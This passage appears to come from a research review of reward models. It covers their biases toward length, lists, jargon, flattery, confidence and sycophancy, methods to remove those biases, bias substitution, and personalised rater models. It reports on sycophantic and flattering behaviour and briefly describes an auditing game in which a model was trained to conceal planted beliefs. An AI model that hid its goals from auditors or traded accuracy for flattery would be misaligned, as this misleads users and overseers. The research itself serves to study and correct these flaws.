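*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this double rewriting to test five properties, with 100 pairs for each: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The flattery pairs answered questions that stated an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The vagueness pairs answered research questions, where a specific answer is plainly better.

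Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. If people also choose the edited version, the reward model may have learned the preference from raters. If they don't, the model has exaggerated a weaker tendency in its data or picked up the preference elsewhere.

Four reward models trained on the same Skywork pairs agreed with people most closely on list formatting. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, because they favored both much more than people did.

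People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random, so the similar averages don't show that the models had learned when people prefer flattery. Three chatbots used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

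Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The data therefore favoured jargon slightly, while the models favoured it strongly. Across the five properties, the average correlation between having the property and being chosen in the edited pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

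This pattern suggests amplification. For example, technical terms may appear more often in expert answers, so a model can use them as a sign of quality even if raters don't care for them. But the base model could also have contributed, and the researchers did not test this by training a reward model on balanced data. The edits can also change a response's content. In one example, the longer response also recommends exercising for 30 minutes a day, so someone could prefer it for that advice.

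To fix this, the researchers retrained the models on extra pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted property. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured those two properties more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

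### Tests with known answers

Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, where the better response is not a matter of taste. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's newer series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

The length test used school maths problems, each with a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded. The last column shows the result after the researchers removed a "length direction", using a method described below.

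| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded solution wins after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and favoured the longer text. The newer models penalised padding so heavily that they preferred a wrong answer more often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the older bias towards length from the training data.

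Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, but they tested models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and used general questions. The newer models' scores also rise with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, perhaps partly because better responses are longer. A reward model can therefore penalise padding in a maths solution and still tend to score longer responses higher elsewhere.

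To test for overconfidence, the researchers compared a plain answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above an incorrect one. The penalty depended little on whether a model answered the question correctly. On general-knowledge questions that Skywork's Llama model got wrong, it still scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged one 98.6% of the time.

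The order of multiple-choice options mattered too. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first option over the last.

### Removing a direction

To find the length direction, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's final vectors for padded solutions and subtracted the average for short ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction p. They then removed p from each new vector h before scoring it:

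new h = h − (p · h) × p

The earlier toy vector, h = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), illustrates this. With reward weights w = (1, 0.5, −1), it scores 1.5, with the list contributing 2 points and the apology −0.5. Removing the list direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), leaves about (−0.29, 0.22, 0.8), which scores −0.98. Without the list, the response should have scored −0.5. The extra 0.48 is lost because the list and apology directions overlap, so the method also removes part of the apology.

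Removal worked well for hedging, reducing the average penalty from 22.6 points to about zero without making the models always prefer hedged answers. On general-knowledge questions, Skywork's Llama model now favoured the direct wording 65.4% of the time for questions it could answer and 33.7% for those it couldn't.

On maths questions, the spread in the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork's Llama model did not improve.

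Removing the directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than two points. The length fix also had little practical benefit for current models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of the DeBERTa model.

### Agreement and familiar style

Fein and colleagues failed to remove sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with an answer the user suggests. They used questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then scored the suggested answer highest 24% to 63% of the time.

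Removing an "agreement" direction also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of questions, Skywork's larger Qwen model gave in to wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But it also corrected only 16.8% of its own errors when given a correct suggestion, down from 57.0%. On maths questions, the Ai2 model gave in to wrong suggestions more often after the removal, with the rate rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

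The researchers also found signs that reward models give higher rewards to the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, so inheritance from the base model can't fully explain this. The researchers didn't edit responses to change style alone, so responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B may have scored higher because they were better.

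### What success with one direction shows

In a standard reward model, removing p from the final vector has exactly the same effect on the score as removing it from the reward weights:

w · (h − (p · h) × p) = (w − (w · p) × p) · h

When the method works, it shows that a surface property affected the score mainly through one direction in the last layer. The model added or subtracted points for that property in much the same way whatever else the response contained. The method doesn't show how earlier layers detect the property, or whether they represent it with only one direction.

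Fein and colleagues also tested the final vectors directly. They trained a classifier to separate padded from short solutions, removed the direction it used from the vectors, and trained a second classifier. In the Ai2 model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing, so one direction held nearly all the information about length that such a classifier could use. In the smallest Skywork model, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so length was spread over several directions.

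For sycophancy, the first classifier was meant to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, but it scored only 0.49 to 0.77. If the final vector barely distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, removing a single direction can't eliminate the first without also affecting the second.

The evidence on style is less clear. Fein and colleagues class style with sycophancy as a complex bias, but in four of the five models, removing one direction lowered the style classifier's score to about 0.54, much as it did for length. They describe their categories as a practical guide to which biases a simple fix can handle, rather than a claim about the model's geometry.

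### One bias in place of another

Success on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracted points for every token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
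| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

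The researchers' explanation is that a chatbot under pressure to be brief drops its hedges first, because hedges take up words and reward models give them lower scores. That fits the small rise in confidence, but the loss of accuracy was large. Shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy more directly.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always tell a real fix from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the chatbot that the reward model will train. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, and both properties follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With the training strength β set to 1, the ideal formula for RLHF given earlier shifts average confidence by

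1 + (correlation between length and confidence)

If length and confidence are unrelated in the original chatbot's responses, confidence rises by 1 both before and after the developer removes the reward for length, so the edit causes no problem. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, confidence rises by only 0.5 before the edit, because rewarding length also lowers confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise to 1. The reward model, the edit and the test responses are the same in both cases.

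The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. But Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that responses produced under the corrected reward had improved, but didn't show what had happened to other biases.

Fein and colleagues' direction-removal method is among the 30, and two of its designers, Lamparth and Fein, led the review. Removing the length direction helped four reward models choose the best of 64 responses to general requests. But the Ai2 model's new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its old ones, after an adjustment for length.

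Another method, by Huang and colleagues, cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of responses to many prompts. But reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models now gave higher rewards to shorter responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a corrected reward model to train at least two chatbots or select from their responses, and reporting any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. Length and sycophancy can be linked. Among 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. But the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment.

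### Explanations that make predictions

These experiments start from a list of suspected biases. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to read two scored responses and propose reasons for the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model tested each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer reasons that passed both tests.

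After this training, 38% to 48% of the explainer's reasons passed both tests, depending on the models used. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's reasons and 19% to 23% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of attributes. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of the reasons would pass. The explainer therefore finds real influences, but most of its reasons fail.

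A reason can pass both tests and still be wrong, because an edit can change more than the named behaviour. The lower-scoring response to "Why can cattle fly?" said confusingly that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but are not naturally capable of flight. The editor put a clear statement that cattle cannot fly at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the response more accurate as well as more direct.

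In 50 pairs of responses scored by a Mistral reward model, He and colleagues identified six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these behaviours to losing responses and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not require knowing the biases.

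### Planted biases

Nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's biases to check a method against, but researchers can plant known biases in a model themselves. For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they like recipes to include chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They also trained the model to hide these beliefs, then asked teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

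Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach in *Diff Mining*, using a public recreation of that model. They ran this altered model and the original Llama model on ordinary text and recorded which tokens were more likely under the altered model at each position. Then they ranked tokens by how often they were among those whose probability rose most.

The top of the list included "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate", "aluminum" and several forms of "AI". The listed tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a claim that reward models favour Spanish responses that mention a colour.

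An auditor can identify the topic of a bias from a token, but not the bias itself. They couldn't tell from "Kotlin", for example, that the false claim concerned a penalty for one feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to a list they already had, which is easier than deducing an unknown bias.

The planted claims are beliefs about reward models inside a language model that writes text, while biases learned from raters are preferences inside a reward model. This method can't be applied directly to a standard reward model because it doesn't predict the next token. The planted claims also concern distinctive subjects, whereas a rater bias may be no more than a 54% win rate for jargon, spread over thousands of subjects and mixed with real differences in quality.

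The auditing game is therefore good evidence about whether auditors can find hidden beliefs, but weaker evidence about whether they can find rater quirks. A closer test for quirks would change the labels in a preference dataset so that responses with some property, such as jargon, win slightly too often, train a reward model on those labels, and ask auditors who don't know the property to find it.

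### Confidence, structure and warmth

Even a perfect edit can't show whether a preference is a quirk or a value. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Whether a feature is spurious can therefore depend on which others are listed. Bullet points might count as relevant if they make a response easier to read, but as spurious once "easy to read" is listed as a separate feature. The definition also requires someone to decide what true quality is.

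Structure is the best candidate for a value, since people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. But the pairs came from short, general questions, and a habit of choosing lists would have produced the same result. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked most of their raters to explain each choice, and those explanations could show how many were thinking about ease of reading.

Confident wording is useful when it indicates that an answer is likely to be right. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that choice tracked whether the model could answer the question.

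Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in its Llama model. The preference for confidence was mostly a quirk in the Qwen model but carried useful information in the Llama model. A preference for precise statements of uncertainty needs equally careful interpretation. One of He and colleagues' edited responses states "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, which would be helpful if the figure had a basis, but the editor made it up.

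It is harder to tell whether a preference for warmth reflects values or rater habits, because there is often no correct answer to compare a warm reply with. He et al. found that the Mistral reward model favours friendly, validating language, and they suggest a link to sycophancy. Many people would endorse choosing a reply for its kindness when the user is grieving, but perhaps not when the user asks how to convert units.

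A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. People can value warmth despite these side effects, so the finding doesn't make their preference for it a quirk. Researchers could adapt the earlier test for layout quirks, using warm and plain versions of the same reply, some correct and some mistaken. If raters chose the warm version when it endorsed a user's mistake, but said on reflection that they shouldn't have, that part of the preference would be a quirk.

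## Modelling each rater: do the learned dimensions stand for demographic groups?

A modest overall preference for warm replies could mean that everyone likes warmth a little, or that some raters love it and others dislike it. A standard reward model can't distinguish these cases because its inputs don't include who made each choice. Several teams have therefore built reward models that describe each rater with a short list of numbers. If those numbers mostly encode a rater's age, sex or country, they are demographic proxies; otherwise they describe something more personal, which could be a value or a habit.

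### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call their design a reward-feature model. A language model turns each response into a list of features, which is the same for every rater. Each rater also has a list of weights, and the reward is

reward for rater = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

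These reward features are latent factors, because their meanings are not set in advance. Suppose two of them happen to measure brevity and visible structure. The first rater gives brevity a weight of 2 and structure a weight of 0.5, and the second gives brevity 0.5 and structure 1. Both raters judge two answers about the yellowing houseplant.

| Answer | Brevity | Structure | Score for first rater | Score for second rater |
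|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Bulleted list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives the first rater a 73% chance of choosing the sentence and the second an 82% chance of choosing the list. A standard reward model trained on equal numbers of their choices would predict that the sentence wins about 46% of the time, which is nearly a tie, even though each rater has a clear preference.

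To add a new rater, the researchers keep the features fixed and fit only the weights to a few of that person's choices. This is convenient because the rater doesn't have to explain the choices, but it also means the model has no information about the reasons for them.

### Four ways to find the features

Barreto and colleagues start with a small Gemma model and replace its last layer with one that outputs several numbers instead of a single number. They then train the whole model and the raters' weights together on choices labelled with a number identifying the rater.

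In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) begin with a table that has a row for each rater, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 to record which response the rater chose. Singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates the table by multiplying a few numbers for each rater by a few numbers for each pair. A neural network learns to predict a pair's numbers from its text. Further training adjusts the network and the raters' numbers together to make the recorded choices more probable. When training started from random numbers instead of those from SVD, the results varied much more from run to run.

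*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a small layer to turn the 4,096-number vector from a finished Skywork reward model into several scores, one for each learned dimension. A rater's weights on these scores can't be negative and must add up to 1. If some raters like lists and others dislike them, the model therefore needs one dimension that rewards lists and another that penalises them. Each dimension is closer to a complete set of preferences than to a single property, and each rater is modelled as a weighted mix of these sets.

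*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo et al., 2025) finds dimensions without knowing who made any choice. For each pair of responses, the method subtracts the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's, then applies principal component analysis to the differences. Each resulting direction gives a separate score, and a new user's choices determine how to combine the scores. The paper gives some directions names such as helpfulness, safety and humour.

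This method pools all raters' pairs, so a direction may reflect variety in the responses rather than disagreement between raters. The directions' names also need checking, because when Movva and colleagues used the same technique, few of the directions they found received a name that passed their tests.

### How much rater weights improve prediction

The table shows how often models correctly predicted the choices of raters who were absent from the main training data.

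| Raters | Choices used to fit each new rater's weights | One score for everyone | Rater weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated (Barreto and colleagues) | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 simulated (Bose and colleagues) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 643 real, PRISM (Bose and colleagues) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 real, Reddit summaries (Bose and colleagues) | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

Barreto and colleagues invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of vowels. They then relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs to match these tastes. With 32 learned features, accuracy rose from 54.8% after one choice from a new rater to 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90.

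An ordinary reward model was trained without rater identities, then given a personal last layer for each new rater. It scored 62.9%, about the same as using one score for everyone. This suggests that rater identities matter while the model is learning its features, but the comparison is uneven because each personal layer had to learn 1,024 weights from ten choices.

In another test, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as stand-ins for raters. Rater weights matched or beat a single score in most cases. But each reward model already averages over many people, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works for individual people.

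The simulated raters in the table from Bose and colleagues also come from reward models. Each blends ten such models, though most are close to a copy of just one. A method that assumes raters' tastes are blends should therefore do well on them.

The results for real people are more informative. On PRISM, the gain was a surprisingly large ten percentage points from only about four choices per person. PRISM raters wrote their own prompts, so a rater's weights may partly reflect what that person asks about. Shenfeld and colleagues considered the original PRISM choices unsuitable for their method because raters did not judge the same prompts.

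For the Reddit summaries, the gain over the single-score model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training rater supplied 150 choices instead of 100. Small datasets may therefore exaggerate the benefit of modelling raters separately. One way to check would be to shuffle the weights among raters, as Andrews and colleagues did in effect for comparisons of faces. If accuracy barely fell, the gain would have little to do with individual taste.

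Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used simulated raters, but they also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. They estimated weights from 15 choices by each volunteer. In 15 further comparisons, volunteers preferred a personalised response over GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

The personalised responses were rewrites of the default, selected from a large pool. Some volunteers may have liked the rewrites better, whoever they were meant for. Offering each person a rewrite selected for somebody else would separate the effect of personalisation from a general preference for the rewrites.

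### What the dimensions mean

Neither Barreto and colleagues nor Bose and colleagues name the dimensions they learned. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each could represent a criterion people use, but accurate predictions don't establish this. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. Their penalty on large weights limits the size of the numbers but, as with Community Notes, doesn't determine which rotation of the features the model learns.

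The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of how many distinct tastes exist. Barreto and colleagues used 32 features for raters whose tastes involved 13 properties. Bose and colleagues chose between 2 and 50, depending on which number predicted best. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight dimensions for one dataset and six for another, where adding more brought little improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about naming the learned dimensions. They had GPT-4o play 84 raters, each with two traits drawn from seven contrasts, such as formal or informal and verbose or concise. After learning the dimensions, they found the main directions of variation and showed GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits they had assigned to the raters.

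This shows that the method can recover some known tastes from choices. The result can't show whether real raters differ in the same ways, because the researchers chose how the simulated raters would differ.

For their version of PRISM, they gave GPT-4o real participants' profiles, including age, gender, religion and ethnicity, and asked it which response each person would prefer. A dimension that separated religious from non-religious raters in these data could therefore come from GPT-4o's assumptions about religious people. Testing whether the division is real would require the participants' own choices.

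### Group averages and individual choices

Claims that these dimensions stand for demographic groups often combine three ideas, none of which guarantees the next: that groups differ on average, that knowing someone's group helps to predict that person's choices, and, the strongest, that a learned dimension encodes group membership.

Suppose 70% of younger raters and 60% of older raters prefer lists. With 1,000 raters in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the groups differ on average. But knowing a rater's age doesn't change the best guess, which is "list" for both groups and is right 65% of the time overall. Age improves the estimated probabilities slightly, but if people are consistent, one earlier choice from the same person could be far more useful.

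Movva and colleagues found that the weight on paragraphs differs by age, gender and education. This is evidence of average differences between groups, but it doesn't measure how well those attributes would predict an individual rater's preference for paragraphs or lists.

### Attributes that identify individuals

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model can learn how rater attributes affect ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The raters judged single texts rather than choosing between responses, but the researchers used a Llama model with a layer that predicts ratings, which is the same kind of model as a reward model.

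They trained the model on four versions of the input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with the rater's ID number; and the text with both the demographic details and the ID number. They trained each version 30 times on each dataset to measure how much the results varied.

When the test used new texts but raters already seen in training, the attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. Identification numbers improved predictions much more, and adding attributes to the numbers brought no further gain. The improvement from attributes is therefore not enough to show that the model had learned how different groups judge texts.

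The researchers then tested the model on new raters. The model has no past ratings to connect with a new rater's identification number, so the number can't help it predict. Group patterns should still help, since new raters share attributes with people in the training data, but the improvement from attributes was negligible.

A further analysis by Orlikowski and colleagues explains the difference between the two tests. The model was mainly using the attributes to recognise individuals. Attributes helped most for raters with a unique combination and brought no consistent gain for those with a common one. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while some other combinations belonged to just one person and so identified that person.

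The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare combinations of attributes have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. That could explain part of the gain for familiar raters, but recognition better explains the failure on new raters.

The negative result doesn't rule out small group effects, because the tests on new raters covered only 25 people for safety and 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness. The attributes also left out politics and religion, which may matter more for some judgments than age or education does.

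### Past ratings, written values and demographics

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with two other descriptions of a rater, a list of the person's past ratings and a value profile. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read those ratings and wrote the value profile, a short description of the person's values.

For each kind of description, they trained a Gemma model to predict ratings and tested it on new raters. They measured how much the description reduced the loss compared with giving the model no information about the rater. This measure can detect small improvements in the predicted probabilities even when the model's most likely rating stays the same.

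Across the four largest datasets, past ratings were generally the most informative. Value profiles, which Gemini wrote from those ratings, kept more than 70% of the ratings' useful information. Demographics added little in two of the three large datasets that recorded them, one on hate speech and one on the safety of chatbot conversations. In the third, a set of American survey questions called OpinionQA, demographics were more informative than value profiles. These demographics include political affiliation, a strong clue to political opinions.

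Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups using only their past ratings. They chose a few value profiles and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted that person's answers. On OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another was mostly liberals, even though the procedure used no data on political affiliation.

In the chatbot safety data, the groups cut across every recorded demographic category. Dividing the raters into two groups kept 60% of the useful information about them. One group's profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's described sensitivity to potential harm.

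This looks like a difference in values, but it might also be a rating habit, such as choosing "unsafe" when in doubt.

The written profiles are not direct evidence of values either. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. In one test, Gemini was given two profiles and the two sets of predictions they produced, and it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The predictions therefore follow the profiles' wording in a sensible way. The raters themselves would have to judge whether the wording fits them, and the researchers leave that kind of evaluation to future work.

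The comparison also favours past ratings and the profiles based on them, because both come from the task the model has to predict. The results for chatbot preferences, the closest case to an ordinary reward model, are uncertain because the dataset, taken from PRISM, had only about 8,000 ratings and the differences between methods were noisy.

### Where demographic structure helps

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) argues that models need a structure suited to group differences. Its model contains several small networks, called experts. For each rating, a gate receives the text, a list of numbers for the rater and further numbers for the rater's demographics. It sends these to two or three of the experts, and their combined output predicts the rating.

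They compared this design with earlier systems on five datasets. On the largest, which covers toxic comments, it had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did best for most groups on offensiveness and on doctor-patient conversations. On politeness it only tied with the best system for some groups, and on safety it did worse than a Llama model trained with Orlikowski and colleagues' method.

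These results seem to contradict *Beyond Demographics*, which used the same offensiveness data, but Xu and colleagues tested their model on new texts mostly with raters it had seen in training. For offensiveness, 92% of raters overlapped between training and testing, as did at least 85% in three of the other datasets. The model also receives numbers specific to each rater, so it can learn individual habits directly. Its advantage over other systems therefore can't show how much the demographic information contributed.

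The toxicity data provide a better test of group patterns because the overlap was only 40% and there were 17,172 raters. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a model's error in training can differ from its error across the whole population. Adding raters shrinks this bound towards zero, but collecting more choices from the same raters does not, because those choices provide no evidence about other members of a group.

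In Orlikowski and colleagues' tests on new raters, the model learned from between 86 and 1,036 people, depending on the task. That may be too few to learn how age, gender, race and education combine. OpinionQA has about 10,000 raters, so the success of demographics there could be due partly to the number of people and partly to the political subject matter. Repeating the analysis with a few hundred OpinionQA raters would help separate these explanations.

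Subject matter probably also has an effect. Xu and colleagues found that their design helped most when raters disagreed often and demographics predicted the ratings. In the safety data, they found only a weak link between demographics and ratings. This fits Sorensen and colleagues' finding that groups of raters with similar safety ratings were demographically mixed.

Xu and colleagues cite work by Pei and Jurgens, who found that race was the strongest demographic predictor of differences in politeness ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues used the same ratings and found that demographics barely helped predict the ratings of new raters. These results can both be correct if the groups' average ratings differ but their individual ratings overlap heavily, so that knowing a rater's group adds little to a prediction.

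However, identification numbers don't always improve predictions more than demographics do. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions, while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. This may be because a model needs enough ratings from each person to make an identification number useful. If so, demographics could help most when a system has data from many people but little about each one.

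### Testing whether a dimension encodes a group

Even where demographics predict choices, a learned dimension may represent something else. Xu and colleagues found that different experts in their model handled ratings from different racial groups in the politeness data. But the gate receives each rater's race, and the training objective encourages experts to specialise within demographic categories. The design partly builds in this pattern, so it's weak evidence that the ratings alone would have produced it.

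The division on OpinionQA is stronger evidence because it came from the answers alone. But political ideology isn't demographic in quite the same way as age. People often call themselves conservative because of opinions like those in the survey, so a conservative group may represent shared values rather than a demographic proxy for them.

In the study of faces, the raters' weights contained information about nationality, but that doesn't show that any dimension represents nationality. For instance, raters' weights on a dimension for attention to face shape could differ between countries even if the dimension describes how each person looks at faces.

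One way to test whether a dimension stands for a demographic group is to replace each rater's weight on it with the average for that rater's group. If predictions stay about as accurate, the dimension mostly carries group information. If they become much worse, it captures differences between members of the same group. Because dimensions can be rotated, the test should also cover the direction in which the groups differ most. It should use raters whose data did not go into the averages. PRISM contains real choices and demographic information, so researchers could run this test on the dimensions that Bose and colleagues learned.

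## Comparing reward models with opinion surveys and stereotype tests

Most public reward models come without a record of which rater made which choice, so researchers can't model individual raters. They can still compare a reward model with evidence from outside its training data. Some researchers use the model to score possible answers to an opinion survey, then check which group's replies the scores resemble. Others use it to score pairs of texts that differ only in a stereotype, a dialect, a stated identity or a political position.

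### From a survey question to a match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted a method that Santurkar and colleagues had used on language models in 2023. The reward model receives a survey question, the list of possible answers and one of those answers as the response. Repeating this for every answer gives each one a score, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

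share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Suppose a reward model scores answers to whether a town should build more houses, giving "yes" 2, "unsure" 1 and "no" 0. (All the numbers here are invented.) A softmax converts these scores to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. In a survey, 60% of homeowners said yes, 25% were unsure and 15% said no. Among renters, the figures were 85%, 10% and 5%.

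When the answers have a natural order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to produce the other. To turn the model's shares into the homeowners', 6.5 percentage points must move from "yes" to "unsure" and 6 from "unsure" to "no", a distance of 0.125. The largest possible distance is 2, when the whole distribution must move two steps. The match is therefore 1 − 0.125/2, or 0.94. The full test averages this over all the questions.

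| Scores for yes, unsure, no | Model's shares | Match with homeowners | Match with renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95%, 5%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The second row triples every score. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, but it now looks closer to the renters. This is a problem in practice because reward models differ greatly in scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Gayane Ghazaryan and Esra Dönmez report that the average gap between male and female versions of a sentence was 0.002 points in one model and 27 in another, and they attribute the difference to scale.

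The third row shows a model that favors no answer over any other. It seems closer to the homeowners only because their answers are more evenly spread.

### Which groups the models matched

Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The questions came from OpinionQA, which has 493 questions and covers 60 overlapping groups of Americans, and from PRISM. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. Differences in scale could produce that pattern.

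The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lowest. The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91) but hardly at all on whether citizens or non-citizens came first (0.05).

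Part of the ranking may arise because people with strong political views probably give lopsided answers, which any reward model whose scores are close together will match badly. Comparing each reward model with the no-opinion model, which scores all answers equally, would show how much of the ranking remains.

Elle also prompted the models to reflect a particular group's views by describing a person ("I was born as a female"), telling the model to answer as a member of the group, or stating the trait as the answer to a survey question. The effects were statistically detectable but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15). Most models matched the target group better without the prompt, as one might expect of models trained on pooled choices.

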